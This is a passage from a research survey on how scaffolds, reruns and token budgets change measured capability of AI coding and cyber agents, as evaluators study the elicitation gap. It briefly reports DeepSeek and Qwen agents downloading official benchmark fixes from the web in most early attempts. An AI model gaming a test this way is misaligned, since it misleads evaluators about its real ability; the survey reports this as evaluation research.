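When a long task produces more text than the context window holds, a simple scaffold deletes the oldest messages. The scaffold that Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used to test 17 models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* did this, but always kept the instructions. The agent can then lose an early discovery and use its remaining budget making it again.

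Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two versions of a scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both kept a full record of the conversation in time order, but one also shortened old tool results as the context window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the window limited to 20,480 tokens and each attempt to 480 seconds, the plain version solved 43 tasks and the modified version solved 72. The modified version also did better with three other models on the same tasks, without further tuning.

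A context window of 20,480 tokens is small. Mavrin ran gpt-oss-20b with about 131,000, and even that filled up at the high reasoning setting, so Mavrin reran those attempts until the agent reached a final answer. Lewis's result therefore applies when the context window is small or the task is very long. It also combines two changes, shorter tool results and a response to stalling, and the totals do not show how much each contributed.

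### Planning and stopping

Some scaffolds make the model write a plan before it acts, or fix the order of the work in advance. Agentless, a system for repairing software, replaces the open-ended loop with three set stages in which the model finds the faulty code, writes a repair and checks it. A fixed order prevents some mistakes but also rules out some solutions, since the agent cannot go back to an earlier stage when it learns something new. There is little evidence that planning by itself improves results. The Substack writer harryfloyd notes that Anthropic removed a planning step from one of its scaffolds when a new model no longer needed the work broken down for it.

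The order of an agent's actions at the end of a run can matter more than a plan at the start. In SWE-bench, an agent submits a patch, the set of changes it made to the code. Hao and colleagues found agents that committed their changes to the project's history before submitting, which left the patch empty. Checking for an empty patch just before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%.

Failing agents seldom give up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared successful and failed runs for the same pairs of model and scaffold, and the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. A limit on time or tokens therefore cuts off many runs that would have failed anyway, but also some that were close to finishing. Evaluators grade these interrupted runs differently. *Harness or Model?* (2026) stopped agents after 1,200 seconds and graded the changes made by then.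 An evaluator that counts only formally submitted answers would mark such a run as a failure even if the repair was complete.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, and found that each scaffold had a typical way of failing that stayed the same with either model. Runs in Goose mostly failed during reasoning, while runs in OpenHands-SDK failed while checking their work or when they hit the turn limit. The scaffolds differed up to 40-fold in tokens used per solved task, although pass rates for the same model never differed by more than 8 percentage points. The researchers link the extra tokens to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command.

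### Large gaps with the same model

Scaffolds can also change pass rates by much more than those 8 points. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold using the same model had reached 62.2%. They attribute such differences to extra computation, such as choosing the best of several attempts, and to prompts written for the benchmark, with separate instructions for isolating a bug and writing tests. Because of this gap, they made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for models with little elicitation and 87% for models with a lot.

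For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were much closer, at 55% and 66%. The paper's explanation is that people had spent far less effort getting good results from models on Cybench. If that is right, a small gap between scaffolds may show only that few people have tried to get better results. This matters most in fields such as hacking, where evaluators want to know what a determined user could achieve.

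Claw-SWE-Bench shows how much results can differ when the simpler scaffold barely works. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that normally outputs a message to its user, whereas SWE-bench requires a patch. Zheng and colleagues connected it to 350 software tasks in eight programming languages through two different adapters. With the minimal adapter, the model, GLM 5.1, had to write out the patch as text in its final reply. With the full adapter, the agent edited the files directly and the evaluation software generated the patch from those edits. In the paper's June 2026 version, the same model solved 67 tasks (19.1%) with the minimal adapter and 257 (73.4%) with the full one.

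The cause is mostly mechanical. A patch written as text cannot be applied unless its line numbers and surrounding lines are right, and 69.1% of the patches from the minimal adapter failed to apply. Of the roughly 108 that did apply, 67 (62%) were correct. At that rate, 350 usable patches would have solved about 217 tasks, so the unusable patches account for perhaps 150 of the 190 extra tasks that the full adapter solved. This estimate is rough because patches for easy repairs are probably shorter and apply more often. Zheng and colleagues describe the comparison as a diagnostic, not a test of any one component. Either way, the 54-point rise mainly shows how much of the model's existing ability the minimal adapter failed to measure.

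Their second experiment gives a better estimate of how much one working scaffold adds over another. It ran five agents, all with the full protocol, on the same 350 tasks with two models.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1: solved | GLM 5.1: cost | Qwen 3.6-flash: solved | Qwen 3.6-flash: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | $277 | 66.0% | $71 |
| Hermes-agent | 71.1% | $331 | 62.6% | $103 |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | $383 | 58.3% | $49 |
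| GenericAgent | 63.1% | $86 | 38.6% | $15 |
| Nanobot | 60.9% | $769 | 47.4% | $133 |

Each score comes from a single run, and a pass rate near 70% on 350 tasks has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the top three scaffolds are hard to tell apart with GLM 5.1. The best scaffold beat the worst by 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and by 27.4 points with the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash. The most expensive scaffold for each model was among the two worst. When Zheng and colleagues instead kept the OpenClaw scaffold and tried nine models, scores ranged from 48.6% to 78.0%. That spread of 29.4 points is only slightly wider than the gap between scaffolds with Qwen 3.6-flash.

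Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, describes a comparison of ten coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro in which scores ranged even more widely. GLM-5.2 scored between 23.2% and 52.4% depending on the scaffold, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B between 15.2% and 36.0%. The correlation between the scaffolds' ranks with the two models was −0.05, so a scaffold's rank with one model did not help predict its rank with the other. In Zheng and colleagues' table, by contrast, the order is the same for both models except for the last two places, a rank correlation of 0.9.

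Korolev's figures deserve less weight because they appear in an AI-generated summary on the site ClawBeat, which does not identify the original study or give the number of tasks or runs. The gap between the worst and best scores also tends to grow as researchers add scaffolds, and a single badly connected one can produce the lowest score. Without the eight scores in between, readers cannot tell whether 23.2% is typical of a mediocre scaffold or, like the minimal adapter's 19.1%, comes from one that hardly works.

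These cases have different implications for the elicitation gap. An evaluator who sees an agent fail to submit 69% of its patches will notice and fix the fault, so no careful evaluation would report 19.1%. But the 26% for gpt-oss-120b appeared on a public leaderboard, and anyone who relied on it would have badly underestimated the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33% came from a scaffold that its designers built to avoid known pitfalls, so it is the most worrying of the three for anyone who relies on a single evaluation, although part of the difference came from extra computation. For more recent models, several studies find little difference between competent scaffolds.

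### What several scaffolds solve together

Hao and colleagues used another kind of comparison to argue that hand-built scaffolds leave ability unused. They ran GPT-4o in five leading open-source scaffolds and recorded which of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite each scaffold solved. The best scaffold solved 147, while 52 issues were solved by all five and 184 by at least one. They call the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed but another solved "scaffold-fixable headroom", since the same model had solved them with a different scaffold.

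The total of 184 overstates what any one system could deliver, because an agent does not give the same result every time. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a scaffold solves task $i$ on one run. Its expected score is $\sum_i p_i$, but if someone runs it $k$ times and counts every task solved at least once, the expected total is

$$\sum_i \left(1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right),$$

which is higher whenever some tasks are neither certain nor hopeless. Suppose a scaffold always solves 100 of the 300 issues, has an even chance on 94 and never solves the other 106. It averages 147 per run. Five runs of that one scaffold would together solve about 191, more than the five different scaffolds did. If it instead always solved 130 and had an even chance on 34, it would still average 147, but five runs would reach only about 163, and different scaffolds would have to explain much of the rest. Hao and colleagues give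 no results for reruns of a single scaffold, so their figures cannot distinguish between these cases.

Reruns elsewhere suggest that luck plays a large part. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro four times on each of 45 software tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold. The average success rate was 70.6%, but counting the best of four runs on each task raised it to 88.9% with no change of scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as repeating the run did.

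A model can solve more tasks across several scaffolds combined and still be less consistent from one scaffold to another. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks under at least one of six scaffolds, while GLM-4.7-F solved 62. Yet Qwen3-Coder solved only 5 tasks under all six, compared with 15 for GLM-4.7-F. Someone who has to pick one scaffold cannot count on Qwen3-Coder solving all 79 tasks.

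The combined total also assumes that the right answer can be identified. In SWE-bench, hidden tests do this after the fact. Without such tests, a user with five candidate patches does not know which one to keep, and running all five scaffolds costs about as much as the five runs combined. *HARBOR* (2026), which compared four configurations of one scaffold on Terminal-Bench, uses "oracle" for the score that counts a task as solved if any configuration solved it. The name fits a system that knows in advance which configuration will work on each task. To estimate what different scaffolds contribute beyond repetition, researchers would need to compare one run of each of five scaffolds with five runs of the best scaffold.

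## Whether the choice of scaffold still matters for the strongest models

In 2026 several groups compared scaffolds on new models, and their results conflict. Starace found that Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of a set of harder GAIA questions correctly in one scaffold and 56% in another. Studies of coding, machine learning and everyday errands mostly found that scores differ by a few points between good scaffolds, about as much as they vary when the same test is repeated. An evaluator who tests a new model in a single scaffold needs to know which result to expect.

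### Reruns as the baseline

Liu and Han of Shandong University compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one. They used three scaffolds: Claude Code, an open-source product called OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. They tested 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, divided into the 45 that human annotators had rated hardest and the other 447. They blocked the agents' web access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their early attempts.

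A task flips when it passes in one run and fails in another. On the 45 hard tasks, repeating a run flipped 13% of tasks in the median case, and changing the scaffold also flipped 13%. Changing the model flipped 26%. No scaffold reliably won a particular set of tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases where exactly one of two scaffolds passed a task in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold passed both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in the other 7.

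The flip rate also determines how large a difference must be before it means anything. Suppose two setups are equally good, and a share $d$ of $n$ tasks flips between them. Each flip moves the difference in pass rate by $1/n$, up or down with equal probability, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With $d = 0.13$, the standard error of the difference between two setups is 5.4 points for 45 tasks, 3.6 points for 100 tasks and 1.7 points for 445. Two identical setups tested on 100 tasks will therefore score within 7 points of each other about 95% of the time. Liu and Han calculate more exactly that a test with 445 tasks detects a true difference of 5 points four times in five, while a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of 13 points only about half the time. Most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold only once or twice, so they could not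 distinguish small effects from luck.

Judged this way, the three scaffolds performed about the same. On the larger set, averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Liu and Han also tested the older Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without its editing tools, in Claude Code without its command line, and in a Claude Code release from a year earlier. None of these changes altered the result by more than one task.

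This stability is partly a ceiling effect. Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the 447 easier tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added at most 7 points.

The exceptions involved particular pairs of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, apparently because it does not prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the other tasks. The scaffolds differed more in cost than in success rate. The most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per task than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

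### Developers' own scaffolds against general ones

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested whether these products would bring out ability that its own general-purpose scaffolds missed. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. To judge the uncertainty, METR recomputed the horizons on repeated random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

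METR checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens by raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Judging by the transcripts, the commercial products may not have done better because their designers expect a person to check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR's versions of the products were also "rough around the edges", and it did not test GPT-5-Codex, a variant that may suit Codex better.

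*Harness or Model?* made a similar comparison on 80 private tasks, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's agent software and 50.0% in deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with any developer's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's software and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for the difference between the developer's software and deepagents run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus 4.8 and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

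The near-zero average for Opus 4.8 also combines opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems, and

$$\tfrac{61}{80}(-9.0) + \tfrac{19}{80}(23.7) \approx -1.25.$$

The author chose this split after looking at the results, and 23.7 points on 19 problems is only four or five problems, so the pattern needs a new experiment to confirm it. But in other data, too, a scaffold's gains on one model cancel out its losses on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how scaffolds change scores on safety tests, including one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A scaffold that splits the input into parts and then combines the results lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on that test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An average effect near zero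 across models is therefore weak evidence that a scaffold does not matter for a particular model.

### Twelve models in five scaffolds

The largest comparison on current models is *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday errands based on more than 10 million user requests. It tested 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One pairing of model and scaffold would not run, which left 53,100 attempts. Each task comes with a folder of emails, calendars, spreadsheets and other files, some of them out of date, and an attempt passes only if it meets every item on a checklist.

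Averaged over the 11 models that ran on every scaffold, the scaffolds scored between 42.9% (Claude Code) and 45.2% (OpenClaw), while the models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. The study's lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, but OpenClaw led the runner-up, Pi, by only 0.01 points.

The effect of the scaffold on a single model matters more to an evaluator than the average effect across models. The table covers six models whose developers' own scaffolds were included in the test.

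| Model | Developer's own scaffold | Best of five | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7% (Codex) | 65.3% (Pi) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% (Claude Code) | 65.3% (Hermes) | 60.0% (OpenClaw, Codex) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.6% (Codex) | 64.7% (Hermes) | 53.2% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.6% (Claude Code) | 49.3% (OpenClaw, Hermes) | 45.1% (Codex) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% (Claude Code) | 41.9% (Claude Code) | 35.9% (Pi) |
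| GPT-6 Luna | 21.3% (Codex) | 21.3% (Codex) | 15.1% (Claude Code) |

Each of the six models scored within 4 points of its best result across the five scaffolds when run in its developer's own scaffold. Part of that gap is luck, since the highest of five noisy scores tends to be too high. The largest losses came from running OpenAI's models in Claude Code, where they made 144% to 184% more tool calls than their average across the scaffolds. Claude models lost less in Codex, scoring 0.5 to 4.5 points lower than in Claude Code.

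Muse Wonder Full, a Meta model, had the widest gap, scoring 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi. Koc and colleagues did not test Meta's own scaffold, so we can't tell from these results whether 56.0% is close to the model's best.

Some of the differences concern how an agent reports its work. In one task, the agent had to pick a restaurant that suited a whole dinner party and name the files that supported the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because they did not name the files. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only for this reason, and one of nine did in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored every attempt without the items on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first.

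### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

Several papers summarise such results as a percentage of the variation in scores that comes from the model and a percentage that comes from the scaffold. Koc and colleagues write each score as a sum,

$$S_{mh} = \mu + a_m + b_h + e_{mh},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far model $m$ lies above or below it, $b_h$ is the same for scaffold $h$, and $e_{mh}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair, including noise. The model's share is $5\sum_m a_m^2$, with one term for each of the five scaffolds, divided by the sum of all the squared deviations $(S_{mh} - \mu)^2$. Across the 11 models, the model accounts for 95.7%, the scaffold for 0.36%, and the pairing for 4.0%.

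These shares depend on which models are compared. The 11 models include very weak ones, which makes $a_m$ large. For the five best models, Koc and colleagues report shares of 65.6% for the model and 16.5% for the scaffold. Applying the same formula to the published scores of only the top three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gives about 2% for the model, 55% for the scaffold and 43% for the pairing. The three models' averages are only 1.1 points apart, while each model's score varies by 5 to 12 points across scaffolds, mostly because of Claude Code.

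This largely reconciles ShellBench with the argument by Zhang and colleagues that, among frontier models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. Their claim can hold for a buyer choosing between the top three models even though the model accounts for 95.7% of the variation across all the models. Neither percentage measures how many points one model's official score falls below its best.

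The most quoted low figure for scaffolds also comes from a narrow comparison. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. In their statistical model of whether an agent succeeds, reasoning ability, measured with separate question sets, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The task's domain and breadth accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they tested only three models, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only two scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a similar loop that passes tool calls in a structured format. The low share is good evidence that choosing between those two scaffolds hardly matters, but little evidence about scaffolds that differ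 more.

### Where large gaps remain

Starace published predictions before running the experiment, which compared three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor that used the tools and a rater that reviewed progress. The third wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the scaffold that included the rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5 the gap was about 6 points.

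One prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the Claude family on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model depended on the scaffold as much as the weakest.

The 28-point gap is hard to interpret because the scaffolds did not have the same tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser that the model had to operate step by step, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. With Opus 4.7, those two scored almost the same and well above ReAct, as one would expect if the gap came more from the tools than from the division of roles. But the structure of the loop did matter for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 86.0% of the harder questions with the plan-first scaffold and 75.2%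 with the rater, using identical tools.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan or review its work may replace some of the thinking the model would otherwise do in reasoning mode. Liu and Han found a hint of this in a test on only 45 tasks. When they switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in the minimal scaffold but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two fuller ones.

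The third problem is that half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level had missing data, mainly because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software could not read. The 28-point figure leaves out the attempts that failed this way. If they count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus 4.7 is 14 points. The true gap is probably in between, because some of the lost attempts would have succeeded. Liu and Han report that the same model's scores in three scaffolds spanned 7.2 points on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, based on one run of each combination.

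Tasks without a clear end point are another reason to expect large gaps. In a June 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would lead a smaller model to produce poems a hidden judge would like, and it could have only a limited number of poems scored. The agents tended to stop early, and the larger their allowance, the smaller the share of it they used. The researchers then told the agent in its instructions that very high scores were possible and gave it general advice on searching. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever an agent submitted its answer, a fresh copy took over with a written summary of the work so far. Together these changes roughly doubled the final score at every allowance. For GPT-5.5, adding one sentence about what was achievable raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the study's scale.

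Some of this gain came from the improved agents running for longer. But the note raised scores without increasing the number of poems scored. Simply telling the agent to keep working did not help much. Most of those agents eventually replied that they had run out of ideas, with more than half of their allowance unused on average. A few sentences may have made such a difference because an agent with an open-ended goal has to judge for itself whether more effort is worthwhile, whereas a coding agent can run the tests and see that it has finished.

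Public leaderboards also show large gaps between scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same model's scores in different scaffolds often differ by much more than the margins of error. But these scores come from what people chose to submit, and teams put different amounts of effort into different models, so the gaps may reflect that effort as well as the design of the scaffold.

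### Gains that move into the weights

Strong models depend less on coding scaffolds, probably in part because their developers now train them inside such scaffolds. McAteer (2026) describes a cycle in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* in which a new model learns to do what part of the scaffold did, and engineers then delete that part. Even in METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's fine-tuning improved performance far more than METR's later work on the scaffold did.

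Machine-learning engineering offers a cleaner test, because researchers in that field had built elaborate scaffolds that search through many candidate programs or coordinate several agents. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared four of these scaffolds with one long session of a simple coding agent. In each comparison, all the systems used the same model and hardware and had 24 hours for each of 30 past data-science competitions. The simple agent matched or beat the elaborate scaffolds with every frontier model. One scaffold did better with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, but the margins of error overlapped.

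In separate tests, Brilliantov and colleagues added parts one at a time. Letting the model run code, instead of only replying in text, had by far the largest effect. Once the model could run code, no search method or team of agents produced a significant gain. In the transcripts, the simple agent switched between trying new techniques and refining old ones without being told to. Brilliantov and colleagues attribute this to training on tool use, which fits the data, although they did not vary the training.

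Experiments that vary the training show how much of a gain can be limited to one scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. The rows below show one model before and after another team fine-tuned it on recorded runs from OpenHands, a widely used open-source scaffold.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
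|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Gain in points | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

Most of the gain carried over to Claude Code, but only about a quarter carried over to mini-SWE-agent. A different fine-tuned model scored 52.6% in OpenHands and 8.4% in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool calls. Fine-tuning appears to increase an existing dependence on the scaffold, since one of the models Thangarajah and colleagues tested scored 29.0% in OpenHands and 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent before fine-tuning. They conclude instead that fine-tuning creates the dependence.

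Training can also remove such a weakness. *Finding the Right Fit* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's own scaffold, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model had presumably already learned most of what it could from Qwen Code. A lack of training in the scaffold may also explain why OpenAI's models did badly in Claude Code on ShellBench, but it cannot be the only factor, because Claude Fable 5.2 did better in Hermes, an independent scaffold, than in Claude Code.

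If models learn to do what a scaffold used to do for them, the scaffold's remaining instructions may hinder them. In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold with a prompt of about 200 words, a command line, a memory that the model edits itself and a meter that shows what it has used. The model sets its own time limits and decides what to remember. This scaffold beat the developer's own (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) in all 11 settings tested, across three families of frontier models, by an average of 5.1 points and at 49% lower cost. With weaker models, the developers' scaffolds did better.

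Zeng and colleagues designed the winning scaffold, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The only one so far is very small. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), a post on a company's site, reports 64 runs of two scaffolds built for the test. Both scaffolds passed every ordinary task, and the minimal one cost 13% to 17% less. They differed in passes only on a software build that takes 35 seconds, because one scaffold cut off every command after 20 seconds. The minimal scaffold was also better for the weaker model, Haiku 5.5, contrary to *Freehand*, but the tasks were probably too easy to show whether a weak model needs more guidance.

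Stronger models do not absorb everything a scaffold does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a scaffold may still be unable to do the whole computation itself, unless it is larger or can reason for longer. For example, a model that reliably compares two items may fail to sort ten thousand of them in one reply, while a program that calls it for each comparison succeeds. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that a task longer than the context window will always need some scaffold, and that stronger models absorb the simple parts of a scaffold and make more ambitious ones possible.

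*Harness-Zero* (2026) has some evidence that a scaffold relying on the model's own judgement can gain value as models improve. It compared an automatically improved scaffold with one in which a second copy of the model reviews and edits the first copy's steps. With the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the improved scaffold raised the score from 16% to 48%, while the reviewing copy reached only 36%, even with written guidance. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two methods were nearly equal, at 58% and 57%. An evaluator who tests only a simple loop would miss this gain.

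### When a score is too low

A second scaffold shows an elicitation gap only if it beats the official one by more than reruns of the same scaffold typically differ, while using a similar number of tokens. Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks, the official scaffold solves 40, and a rerun changes the result on 13 of the 100. If a second scaffold solves 46, that doesn't show a gap, because two identical setups often differ by that much. If it solves 54, gaining 17 tasks and losing 3, the official score is too low by about 14 points, give or take 8. An evaluator who tries several scaffolds should run the best one again, on fresh tasks if possible, because the highest of several scores is usually partly luck.

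When a leading model is tested in its developer's own scaffold, with reasoning on and on tasks that have a clear end, current results suggest that its score falls 0 to 5 points short of what it can do. ShellBench supports the lower part of that range and *Freehand* supports the top. With a scaffold built for another company's models, the shortfall can be about 10 points. On open-ended tasks, the official score may be half of what the model can do. The warning sign is a run that ends with most of its budget unspent.

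These figures come mostly from coding and office work, which developers train their models to do. They may be too low for fields that get less attention, such as hacking or laboratory biology. They also do not transfer from one model to the next, since OpenCode was the worst of three scaffolds for one model and the best for another. For each new model, an evaluator would need at least three runs: the official run, a repeat, and one in a different kind of scaffold.

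## How measured capability depends on the token budget

A fair comparison of scaffolds gives each one about the same number of tokens, but the size of that budget can also change scores greatly. An agent that fails a task with 2 million tokens may solve it with 20 million in the same scaffold. Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In 2026 it published several studies that tested the same models with both ordinary and very large budgets.

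### What a long run does with extra tokens

An agent usually reads files that turn out not to matter, tries approaches that fail, and checks and fixes its work before it reaches a solution. Suppose the shortest route to an answer takes 1 million tokens, but the agent first spends 1.5 million on each of two dead ends and later spends 1 million on checking. It needs 5 million tokens in total, so a cap of 2.5 million stops it partway through the second dead end. The evaluator then records a failure, just as it would for an agent that had no idea how to solve the task.

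A token cap rules out the longest tasks first. If the shortest solution to a task takes 3 million tokens, even an agent that makes no mistakes fails under a cap of 2.5 million. Under the same cap, an agent can make many mistakes and still finish a task whose shortest solution takes 100,000 tokens.

These budgets are far larger than any context window because they count text every time the model reads it, and an agent rereads its transcript at each step. With a transcript of 100,000 tokens, 100 steps use 10 million tokens even if the agent writes very little. The scaffold keeps the transcript within the window by replacing older steps with a summary (compaction). In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran agents for up to 100 million tokens, and in one of those runs only about 3 million were new text. Model providers usually charge much less for reread text, so long runs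 cost less than they would if all their tokens were new.

### The capability curve

A capability curve plots an agent's success rate against its token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the full paper behind much of AISI's work on budgets, construct it from long runs. Let $s_i$ be the final score of run $i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as 0 at every budget below $\kappa_i$ and as $s_i$ from there on. The curve is the average over $N$ runs:

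$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if the run had succeeded by budget $t$ and 0 otherwise. If five runs succeed at 0.4 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens and two fail, the curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million. An ordinary benchmark score is one point on this curve. If the curve is still rising where the evaluator stopped, the score is only a lower bound.

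This method probably understates what agents can do with small budgets. It takes the score for a budget of 1 million tokens from a run in which the agent could use many more, and an agent that knew it had only 1 million might explore less and submit sooner. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget for this reason, but adds that nobody knows how large the effect is. The curves therefore probably overstate the gain from large budgets.

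### Cyber tasks with larger budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, tested models released before and during November 2025 on private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The older models gained less. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

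Success rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. This fits $S(t) \approx a + b \log_{10} t$, where $S(t)$ is the success rate at a budget of $t$ tokens and $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase. Each further point therefore takes more tokens than the last. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds 10 points, the next 10 points take 90 million more tokens.

AISI found the same pattern on two simulated networks where an agent must complete a long chain of steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent. On the 32-step company network, the average number of steps completed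 with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps. The other network, a simulated industrial control system, was much harder, and even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that an agent's successes on any one task tend to come at similar token counts, so its success rate on that task climbs steeply around one budget. The average over many tasks rises smoothly because the tasks have different thresholds. If thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 100 million tokens, each of the four tenfold increases in budget adds 25 percentage points to the average.

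The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the benchmark contains. A curve can flatten because the model has reached its limit, or because the benchmark lacks longer tasks that a larger token budget would make solvable.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

The thresholds follow a rough rule. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, plots the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve a task against the time the task takes a skilled person. It covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. The relation is a power law,

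$$N \propto T^{k}, \quad k \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

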